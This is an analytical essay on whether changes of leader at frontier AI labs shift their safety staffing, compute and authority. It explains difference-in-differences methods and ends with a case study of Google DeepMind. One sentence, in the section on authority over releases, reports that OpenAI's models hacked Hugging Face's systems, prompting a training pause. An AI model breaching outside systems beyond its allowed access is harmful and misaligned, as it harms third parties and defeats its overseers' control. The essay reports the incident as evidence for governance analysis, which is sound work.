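# Leadership changes at AI labs and what they show about resources for safety

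## What a change of leader can show about safety spending

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a handful exist, according to Epoch AI's online data collection *Leading AI companies*. These labs also employ people who try to find and reduce dangers in the models. A lab's safety allocation is the staff, computing power, money and decision-making authority it gives to this work.

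AI labs differ in the resources they give to safety and in their leaders' views of the risk. Some leaders have warned for years that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, while others think the worry is overblown. If the labs with worried leaders turn out to have larger safety teams, did the leaders cause that?

### Why a comparison of labs cannot settle it

The labs do not publish safety headcounts, so outsiders can only estimate them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) described a "disturbing imbalance" between safety staffing and the money spent on more powerful systems. Her figures come from Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives them in full. Glass.ai found 373 people in full-time safety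 work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Nearly a third of them, 119, were at Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number.

If the figures are roughly right, they fit the idea that a worried leader builds a big safety team, but they also fit other explanations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI in 2021 because he thought it too commercial, and co-founded Anthropic as a more safety-focused lab. People who agreed with him could join, and investors who disagreed could stay away. The same conviction may therefore explain who leads Anthropic, who works there and what it spends on safety, so the headcount doesn't show what would happen if someone else took over Amodei's job. People and investors are still sorting themselves among labs in this way. *What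 are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs in two years. One of the most prominent is Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024.

Differences in business model also make it harder to compare labs' safety staffing. Google's sales organisation distributes DeepMind's Gemini models, so DeepMind's job adverts reveal little about sales, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI advertise for their own sales staff, as Epoch AI found. If two labs each have 100 safety researchers among 2,000 employees and one then hires 500 salespeople, its safety share drops from 5% to 4% without any decision about safety.

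Economists have met the same difficulty in ordinary companies. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed top managers from one firm to another, reasoning that a habit that moves with a manager is probably the manager's own. They found that differences between managers explain a significant part of the variation in how firms invest, finance and organise themselves. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) used the same approach in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* and found that managers also affect a firm's exposure to market-wide risk. A lab's leader could therefore plausibly shape its safety allocation. But the method requires managers who have worked at more than one firm, and very few people have run two frontier labs.

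Owners also choose their managers. *Managerial Style and Attention*, a theoretical paper by Dessein and Santos, argues that in complex environments small differences in managers' expertise can lead to dramatically different firm behaviour, because managers spend their limited attention in ways that amplify those differences. It adds that owners prefer managers with task-specific expertise only in such environments. An AI lab is surely a complex environment. If the theory holds there, a leader with a product background might well neglect safety work, and the board might have hired that leader to put products first.

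A better approach is to follow one lab through a change of leader. The lab's history, location and business model are much the same a year before the change and a year after it, so they cannot explain why its allocation to safety rose or fell.

### What safety teams do and who decides their resources

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to evaluate catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, including cyberattacks, biological threats and models that act with greater autonomy, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Other safety staff write the reports that accompany major launches, or research alignment, which means making a system's behaviour match human intentions. Much of the testing now follows written rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published policies on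 how they will evaluate and mitigate severe risks. Whether a bad test result delays a launch depends on who has authority over the launch.

Several people or bodies can hold that authority. A chief executive sets priorities for the whole company, and a head of research divides scientists and chips among projects. Above them, a board can dismiss the chief executive, and a parent company such as Google can set the budget of a division such as DeepMind. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that Aleksander Madry, a former head of Preparedness, returned to OpenAI in October 2026 to work on safety because the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked him to. Sam Altman, the chief executive, thanked Madry for accepting "our request", which suggests that at least two people were involved in the decision.

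Job titles are an unreliable guide to when a lab's leadership changes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a report by The Verge that Altman remained OpenAI's chief executive while its president, Greg Brockman, ran daily operations. A researcher who tracked only changes of chief executive would miss that shift.

### Natural experiments, confounders and reverse causation

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes one thing for some groups and not others, so the researcher can try to estimate the effect of the change. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the minimum price for alcohol that the Scottish government introduced in 2018. England had no such policy, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in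 the two countries before and after that date. In a study of AI companies, the lab with the new leader corresponds to Scotland, and a comparison lab without a leadership change corresponds to England. The researcher uses the comparison lab to estimate what would have happened at the first lab if its leader had not changed.

Researchers disagree on how much the term should cover. Craig and colleagues prefer the broad sense just given. *Natural experiments for the evaluation of place-based public health interventions* reports the view of the political scientist Thad Dunning, who reserves the term for cases where chance, or something very like it, decided who was affected. A change of leader at an AI lab meets the broad definition but nearly always fails Dunning's, because boards choose chief executives deliberately. A leader's sudden death or illness comes closer, and economists have studied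 such cases. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* describes a similar problem with a fast-food chain that chose to print calorie counts on its menus. Its customers may have differed from those of other chains in ways that nobody measured, and those differences could account for what they bought afterwards.

Such a hidden difference is a confounder, which for the labs means a third factor that influences both the leadership change and the safety allocation. Preparation for a stock-market listing is a plausible example. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported a series of departures while the company was preparing to go public, and the same preparation could shift money towards products, whoever was in charge. Confounders can also lead to more safety work. Madry said he returned because AI progress had entered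 a "different regime", and a month earlier OpenAI had given its model Astra the highest cyber capability rating under its own rules. If OpenAI's safety spending rises in the following year, Madry may deserve some of the credit, but the company might have spent the money without him.

Reverse causation can also mislead. A dispute over safety resources can cause a leader to leave, and the departure can then seem to have caused the change in resources.

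### The difference-in-differences calculation

The standard way to use a comparison lab is to take the before-and-after change at the affected lab and subtract the change at the comparison lab over the same period. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write it as

τ = E[Y₂ − Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₂ − Y₁ | D = 0]

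Y is the outcome, in this case the share of a lab's staff who work on safety, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after. D is 1 for labs that got a new leader and 0 for labs that did not. E stands for the average, and τ is the average effect on the labs with new leaders. With a single lab on each side there is nothing to average, and the formula shrinks to

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

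Take two invented labs. Lab A gets a new chief executive and Lab B keeps its old one.

| | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 4% | 2.5% | −1.5 |
| Lab B | 3% | 3.5% | +0.5 |
| Lab A with its old leader (inferred) | 4% | 4.5% | +0.5 |

The estimate is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2 percentage points. It is larger than the observed fall of 1.5 points because, judging by Lab B's record, Lab A's share would otherwise have grown to 4.5%.

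Suppose that without a new leader, a lab's safety share in period *t* would be α + φₜ + εₜ, where α is the lab's fixed traits, φₜ is whatever moves all labs alike in that period (such as a new law), and εₜ is everything else. Subtracting Lab A's earlier figure from its later one removes Lab A's α. Subtracting Lab B's change then removes the change in φ. The result is the true effect of the new leader plus any difference between the two labs in how ε changed. Confounders bias the estimate through that difference. If Lab A alone lost a large customer that year and cut safety staff to save money, the −2 includes the effect of those cuts.

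### What has to hold for the estimate to be right

Roth and colleagues set out the conditions, of which parallel trends is the most demanding. It requires that the two labs' safety shares would have changed by the same amount if no leader had changed. The labs may start from different levels, as A and B do, but the change of leader must not coincide with a different underlying trend. At AI labs it easily might, because boards often replace leaders when a company is in trouble, and such a company may be about to cut its safety work anyway. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. If one treats Lab B's rise as growth of a sixth instead of half a point, Lab A would have reached about 4.7%, and the estimate becomes −2.2 points.

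Researchers usually check earlier years to see whether the two groups were already drifting apart. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have too little statistical power to detect a drift, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that there was none.

The calculation also requires that nobody reacts to the change before it happens, a condition economists call no anticipation. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that researchers really mean that knowing about the plan has no effect, since the literal meaning, that the future does not affect the past, is always true. People at a lab often do know. Chang reported on 9 July 2026 that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July, which gave colleagues two weeks to react. If word gets out at Lab A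 and its safety share has already slipped to 3.5% when the researcher takes the "before" figure, the estimate shrinks from −2 to −1.5. The researcher can avoid this by taking that figure from before the first rumours, if they can be dated. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains that an early drift in the data may come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel, or from both, so the drift alone does not show which condition has failed.

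Finally, the change at Lab A must not affect Lab B. This is perhaps the least realistic condition for frontier labs, which hire from the same small pool. According to Chang, several former OpenAI staff had already gone to Anthropic. If 0.3 points of Lab B's rise came from researchers who left Lab A, Lab B would otherwise have risen by only 0.2 points, and the proper estimate is −1.7. Competition can also affect Lab B. In November 2026 OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models that September had done real harm to its competitive position, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported. A rival that gains from such a pause might use the gain to improve safety or to move faster, and in both cases it is no longer a clean comparison. OpenAI also said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, which would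 at least limit direct imitation.

Even if every condition held, comparing two labs would give one estimate and no margin of error. The usual statistical methods need many affected and many unaffected units, and Roth and colleagues note that they can perform poorly with only a few affected ones. Researchers sometimes combine several comparison units into a weighted average that tracks the affected unit's earlier path. METR's list of twelve companies is a fair guide to how many candidates there are for such an average, and some of them, such as Naver and Nvidia, have little in common with OpenAI.

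### Three events that people run together

News coverage tends to use "leadership" for all sorts of departures and appointments, but at least three events need to be considered separately when assessing safety resources.

A new chief executive changes the person who sets priorities, while the owners who chose that person may stay as they were.

A new owner or board changes whom the chief executive answers to, even when the chief executive stays. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and agreed to his return four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Coding this as a change of chief executive would misclassify it. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, which Zvi noted that day in *AI #195*, also brought in new shareholders while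 Amodei kept his post.

The exit of a safety leader is the hardest of the three to interpret, because it may result from a change in allocation as well as cause one. A respected team head who leaves can take colleagues along and leave nobody senior to argue for computing time, but people also resign because they have already lost that argument. According to Infobae, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay that blamed his exit on the company's broken culture.

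Companies sometimes announce a safety leader's exit and a reorganisation together. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described a successor in charge of both teams. Heidecke may have left because of the merger, or his departure may have prompted it. Either way, the merger matters because a single executive can now move people between safety and other research. Outsiders could tell which came first only if they knew when the company decided on the merger and when Heidecke decided to leave, and public announcements rarely include such dates.

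The date a leader leaves a lab can differ from the date they stopped leading safety work. La Nación described Madry as a former safety head who had resigned in May 2026. Infobae reported that OpenAI had moved him from Preparedness to work on AI reasoning in mid-2024, so a search for the effect of losing him as a safety leader would have to start then, two years before he left the company.

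## How a lab's spending on safety is measured

A researcher checking whether a new leader had cut safety work would ideally start with the lab's safety budget, but outside estimates of AI companies' finances don't include one. Epoch AI divides the operating expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. Safety work could fall under any of these headings, and Epoch AI could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

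Researchers gauge a lab's spending on safety from staff numbers, computing power, published papers and whatever they can learn about who has authority over releases. Most of this information is public only because a company chose to release it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, covers the related question of how far AI now automates AI research. It describes the evidence on that question as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

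### Staff numbers

Headcounts are easy to understand, but Glass.ai's estimate covers only one point in time, so it cannot show a change. Repeated counts from LinkedIn would help, though people often update their profiles months after they change teams, which would make it hard to date a cut. These counts would also leave out an engineer who spends a third of the week on safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, which would include that engineer.

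A regulator can force a company to give exact numbers. After Elon Musk bought Twitter on 28 October 2022, Australia's eSafety Commissioner required the company, now called X, to answer questions about how it enforced its policies on hateful conduct. The answers, which The Independent reported, gave staff numbers for the day before the purchase and the end of the reporting period.

| | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
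|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |

X had previously given only estimates of its cuts. According to the commission, these were the first specific public figures on where the company had made the cuts.

Trust and safety teams at a social network mostly deal with abusive posts and accounts, so the case is little evidence about research on dangerous AI models. But it shows why a total is not enough. Anyone who saw only the 30% cut would not know that nearly all the engineers had gone, or that the cut in the Asia-Pacific region was 45%. The figures also don't show whether Musk gave safety a lower priority than other work. If he cut the rest of the company by more than 30%, trust and safety staff made up a larger share of the workforce after the purchase than before it.

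Growth creates the same ambiguity. Suppose a lab's safety team grows from 20 people to 28 while the whole lab grows from 1,000 to 2,500. The team is 40% larger, but its share of the staff has fallen from 2% to 1.1%. It would have needed 50 people to stay at 2%. A chief executive who says the lab has expanded its safety work and a departing researcher who complains that safety has a smaller share of the staff could both be right.

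Whether size or share matters more depends on the question. For a research problem, such as how to detect deception in a model, size is probably the better guide, because 28 people can get further than 20 however many salespeople the lab hires. Share is more useful when the work grows with the lab, such as when safety staff have to test every new product. It is also a better guide to a leader's priorities, because it reflects how the leader spent the extra money. A study of leadership changes should report both numbers.

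### When a safety team disappears

The end of a named safety team may be relabelling, which means that the lab moves or renames safety staff while some or all of their work continues. News reports often treat the end of a team as a cut in safety work.

A disbanded team is weak evidence that a lab has reduced its safety work. Suppose a lab dissolves a safety team of 20. Five people resign, and the other 15 join the groups that train models and continue the same projects. The work has shrunk by about a quarter, and if the lab then hires five replacements under another job title, it may not have shrunk at all. Better evidence would be what each former member is working on a year later, and whether they still get as much computing time.

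Relabelling can also hide a real cut. A count of departures in 2024 would not have included Madry's move out of Preparedness. The 15 researchers in the example might spend less time on safety each month, without any announcement, because their new managers care mainly about the next launch. A lab could also make its safety team look larger by counting engineers who already worked on reliability as safety staff.

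### Computing power

Compute is harder to observe from outside than staff, who often list their jobs on LinkedIn. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, gives one of the few public figures. It reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

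Anthropic defined safety work narrowly when it estimated safety's share of its compute. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, says the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the figure leaves out separate compute for safety classifiers, which screen a model's use for signs of danger. Anthropic called the estimate conservative for these reasons. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also said some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A lab could therefore assign many of its best staff to safety and still report a small compute share.

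Some news outlets reported a higher figure. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward safety monitoring, depending on the type of research, and Scripps News gave the same range. But the 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. "Monitoring" is also a poor description, because the figure leaves out the safety classifiers.

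The 12% figure is separate from the 6%, and accounts of it conflict. Soni, IT之家 and Business Today all take it as the safety share of the research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. The first reading has more support and is at least arithmetically possible. It implies that AI-driven research used no more than about half of the research compute, because 12% of one half is 6% of the whole. On both readings the overall safety share was 6%, so it is a mistake to give it as "6 to 12%".

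The choice of what to divide by can matter as much as the amount of safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that labs publish a breakdown of all their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and that outside auditors check it. Their invented example is a lab that spends 64% of its compute on research that improves capabilities, 4% on other research, 4% on safeguard classifiers and 21% on customers (including 2% that feeds back into training), with 7% idle. If all of the "other research" is safety research, the lab could report any of these:

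| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All research compute | 6% |
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |

Safety's share can also rise when a lab cuts back on other work. In a second version of the example, the lab deliberately slows down, and capabilities research falls to 20% of compute. If safety research stayed at 4%, its share of research compute would rise from 6% to 17%, even though it used no more compute than before. Anthropic said it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow development.

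Someone also has to decide which projects count as safety. Dean and Larsen would classify anything that benefits capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, and misclassified capabilities work is one of the loopholes that worry them most. As a partial remedy, they suggest that each lab publish descriptions of some 30 projects it did not classify as capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each uses. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather label harmless work "capabilities" than miss useful capabilities work.

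That preference makes sense for a rule meant to slow AI progress, but it produces a low estimate of safety work. A low estimate would be tolerable in a study of leadership changes if the lab used the same strict rule before and after. But if a new leader moved researchers from pure safety projects to projects that serve both purposes, the measured safety share would fall by the full amount of compute those researchers use, even if most of their work still made models safer.

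Another weakness of Anthropic's figure is that it covers only about a week. If a lab uses 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety in a quiet week, and a large training run adds 50 units the week after, the share drops to 4% even though safety researchers still have 6 units. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly, which would average out such swings. Nobody can use compute in a difference-in-differences calculation until Anthropic does this and a second lab publishes comparable figures. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the numbers, but for now readers have to trust the company's own accounting.

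A safety team's share of resources and the amount it receives can diverge much more for compute than for staff. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Annualized, the later figure is roughly ninety times the earlier one. A safety team whose share fell by 90% over that period would still have about nine times as much money for compute. A promise like OpenAI's to give 20% of its compute to safety research therefore means little without a date for measuring the total compute.

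### Published research

Papers are public and dated, so a researcher can count them years later without a lab's cooperation. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did this for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the companies' websites or whose first author listed one of them as an affiliation. They kept those about developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, and sorted them by reading titles and abstracts.

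They found 80 papers. Of these, 31 were about human feedback, which means better ways to train models on people's preferences. Another 19 were about interpreting what happens inside models, 10 were about robustness to unusual inputs, and 9 were about tests for dangerous capabilities. The remaining 11 covered five smaller topics. The three companies had published nothing in two other categories, the risks of interacting AI systems and the control of AI systems that their developers cannot trust.

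Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so labs have a commercial reason to do it. Without that category, the total drops from 80 to 49. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. They also list reasons for a lab to do safety research regardless of who leads it: a good reputation attracts staff and customers, regulators may require the work, and some of it improves the product. They left leaders' values out of their analysis because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of research topics.

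Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition that includes problems with products already on the market, such as bias. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Five companies produced 383 of these and six American universities 795. They divided credit for joint papers by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

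The totals for some labs are small. After the adjustment for authorship, OpenAI had 64 papers on generative AI of all kinds and Anthropic had 62, or about 12 a year each, compared with 969 for Google DeepMind. Only some of these papers were about safety. At a lab with so few papers, one prolific researcher's resignation, or a decision to combine three results in one paper, could look like a change of policy.

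Missing papers can distort measures of a lab's research. Strauss and colleagues note that their sample seems to lack the main version of an OpenAI paper on training with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. They credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations in total, so the omission greatly reduces its measured influence. An early version of Delaney and colleagues' study also left out relevant papers because of a bug in the code, which they later corrected.

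A lab can also do safety research and keep it private. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI publications of all kinds declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research towards the Gemini product probably contributed. A drop in safety papers over the same period would therefore be poor evidence of a drop in safety research. Dividing safety papers by all papers removes the effect of secrecy only if the lab withholds the same share of its safety research as of its other research. The shares may well differ, because publishing some safety methods would help people defeat them and publishing others is good publicity.

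Mergers can also make paper counts hard to compare over time. DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another AI group inside Google, in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues counted only DeepMind's papers before that date and the merged lab's papers after it, so former Brain researchers could raise the count without changing their work. Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind for the whole period, which avoids the jump but makes it impossible to tell which group a paper came from. Publication dates also lag behind decisions. A safety paper published six months after a new leader arrives may describe experiments that the previous leader approved.

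### Authority over releases

Authority has no natural unit, and no organisation reports it regularly. Researchers have to infer it from published safety frameworks, press reports about who works for whom, and occasional launch delays.

Company documents often explain who receives information but not who can act on it. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it shares the unredacted version with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the company's directors. That gives many people the chance to object, but it doesn't show whether an objection from any of them could delay a release.

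A useful record would name the person who approves each launch and note whether that person is also responsible for sales or product deadlines. It would also say whom the head of safety reports to, because that can change while every other measure stays the same. OpenAI's merger of safety and research, for instance, could have left every safety researcher and chip in place. The merger might have given safety staff more influence over how the company trains its models or left them with a boss who had other priorities, and an organisation chart would not show which had happened.

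Actual delays are better evidence. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pause like that can cost a lab more than a year of safety salaries, but headcount figures don't include it. Almost any chief executive might have stopped after an incident that serious, though, so the pause reveals little about OpenAI's. A delay over an ambiguous test result would be more telling, but companies have little reason to publicise those. When a launch goes ahead on schedule, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the safety staff had no objections or objected but lacked the power to stop it.

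## Google: the merger of Brain and DeepMind in 2023

On 20 April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and put Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, in charge of the combined unit. DeepMind's safety researchers therefore kept the same boss, though he now ran a larger organisation.

### The two units before the merger

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Google bought the company in 2014 (Observer, *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts*, 2026), but DeepMind kept some distance from Google's products. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind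 as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in those products. Until 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, listed DeepMind under "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact. Suleyman also set up DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit to study AI's effects on the world, while other researchers worked on the dangers of AGI itself.

Brain belonged to Google Research, and Jeff Dean led Google's AI and research work. Dean's side of the company was better known for research on AI ethics, such as whether a system treats different groups of people fairly. Its two leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left in late 2020 and early 2021. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes both exits as dismissals. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported that Google then put its responsible-AI teams under one executive,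 Marian Croak, to stabilise them. Croak reported to Dean, according to Fortune (2021).

Google also promised to double the size of its AI ethics team. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) found that a year later Google would not give a timeline or say how headcount and funding had changed. Alex Hanna, who had left the team that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said her teams were still growing. Without numbers, nobody outside Google could tell who was right. Either way, the trouble in its ethics research began more than two years before the merger.

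Google also had a Responsible Innovation team outside Brain and DeepMind. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 to apply Google's AI Principles, its rules for developing and using AI, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team was in the global affairs division and checked other teams' projects against the principles.

### What the announcements promised

*Google DeepMind*, by Pichai and Hassabis, includes the message in which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the merger to staff. Pichai wrote that it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". He said the faster progress would come from one focused team backed by Google's computing resources, but he did not explain how the merger would improve safety.

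Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, argued that building general AI safely meant solving very hard scientific problems, which required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution". He announced a new Scientific Board to oversee research and said Legg would be one of the five people deciding its membership. He did not mention a safety team or a safety budget.

Pichai described Dean's new post, chief scientist, as an elevated role. Two anonymous sources told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would not oversee large teams. Both can be true, but the second matters more for safety resources, because an executive without large teams has few people to assign to safety work.

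The responsible-AI researchers stayed in Google Research, where James Manyika, the senior vice-president for technology and society, took over in April 2023. A study that treated all of Google's safety and ethics work as passing from Dean to Hassabis would be wrong about this group for the first year.

DeepMind was already moving closer to Google's products before the merger put Hassabis in charge of Brain. Google was rushing to catch up with ChatGPT, and in February 2023 Alphabet said it would move DeepMind from Other Bets into its corporate costs because other parts of the business were now using DeepMind's technology.

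### Where the ethics staff went

Google Research still had ethics staff in January 2024, when *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Çakmakli, 2024) described the work of a responsible-AI design team there. That same month, Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a summary of reporting by Wired, said that the team's leader, Gennai, had left suddenly and that some employees doubted Google's commitment to responsible AI. The team had roughly 30 people, according to Best of AI's *Google splits up its responsible AI team*. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reported that 90% of the team moved to trust and safety and 10% stayed.

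The break-up of the team could be relabelling. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form, though it gave no details, and Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* places trust and safety in the same global affairs division that the team already belonged to. The team's output is a better test than its name. OODA Loop reports that it carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. If its former members did as many in 2024, and product teams had to take them as seriously, the break-up did little harm. The team had never worked for Dean or Hassabis, so the switch from one to the other is unlikely to have caused the break-up.

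In April 2024 Google moved its responsible-AI teams and remaining model-building teams from Research to Google DeepMind. Announcing both moves in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai said he wanted the responsible-AI teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". UKTN (2024) also described their transfer as a way to bring safety research into development more efficiently. Pichai added that other responsibility teams had recently joined the central trust and safety group, where Google was investing more in testing.

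### How much the AGI safety team grew

Two months before that transfer, Google DeepMind announced an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) described it as a rival to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI far more capable than they are. The new organisation had a broader remit that included bad medical advice and bias. According to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, it combined a new team for AGI safety with the existing Scalable Alignment group. TechCrunch reported that Dragan would split her time between Google DeepMind and Berkeley.

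The best staffing figures come from the researchers themselves. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe their group as the company's main team for technical work on existential risk, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They reported on 20 August 2024 that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first eight months, not quite complete, of 2024.

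Together, the two figures mean that the team nearly doubled, since 1.39 × 1.37 is about 1.90. When a reader asked about the team's size in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a team member replied that anywhere from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted as part of the team. That range implies that the team had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023 and added between 14 and 24 over the next 20 months.

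The team's growth also sped up. At its 2024 pace, it would have grown by about 64% in a full year. Its leader may have needed time to turn new resources into jobs, but the faster growth could equally be because the company was releasing more powerful models and watching OpenAI build a similar team.

These percentages don't show how many people were new to safety work. The member who replied had picked one "arbitrary" boundary for the growth figures and expected other boundaries to give similar results. But using the same boundary throughout doesn't separate new hires from researchers who transferred from Brain and continued their existing safety research.

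The figures also exclude Google DeepMind staff working on present-day safety, such as the Gemini Safety group in Dragan's organisation, which handled safety training for the models Google was then selling. The AGI team could therefore have grown while the total number of safety staff fell, or the other way round.

The safety team's authority is hard to judge. Shah and colleagues said that their small team had led the strategy for Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company tests its models for severe dangers. They conceded that the framework contained no commitments, because the science was at an early stage, and argued that what counts is whether the work gets done. One commenter called the lack of commitments "really alarming". The team had gained staff and influence over policy across the company, but the published rules did not give it the power to stop a launch.

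### The team up to late 2026

The AGI safety team has kept much of its leadership since 2024. Legg was its executive sponsor that year, and Google DeepMind (2025) named him as leader of an AGI Safety Council. In September 2026, Observer reported that he led the technical AGI safety teams. An undated profile by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Anca Dragan*, lists Dragan as director of AI safety and alignment.

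No newer headcount is public, and one would now be harder to interpret. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that their team had done much of the frontier safety work in 2024, but that a "huge number" of teams across Google now shared it. If five security engineers elsewhere in Google took over work that three AGI safety researchers used to do, the AGI safety team's headcount would fall even though more people were doing the work.

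The team has also moved closer to Google's products. It used to avoid working on the Gemini models' immediate priorities because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think today's models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other. Some of their colleagues therefore work with Gemini teams to put safety methods into production. The change has a research rationale and began while Hassabis was still chief executive, which is some reason to doubt that commercial priorities are taking over the team's time.

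Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that he would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the unit and report to Pichai. Dean was leaving to start a new company. Neither Pichai's message nor Hassabis's mentioned the safety teams. The AGI safety team now presumably reports through Kavukcuoglu to Pichai, with Legg as its most senior advocate.

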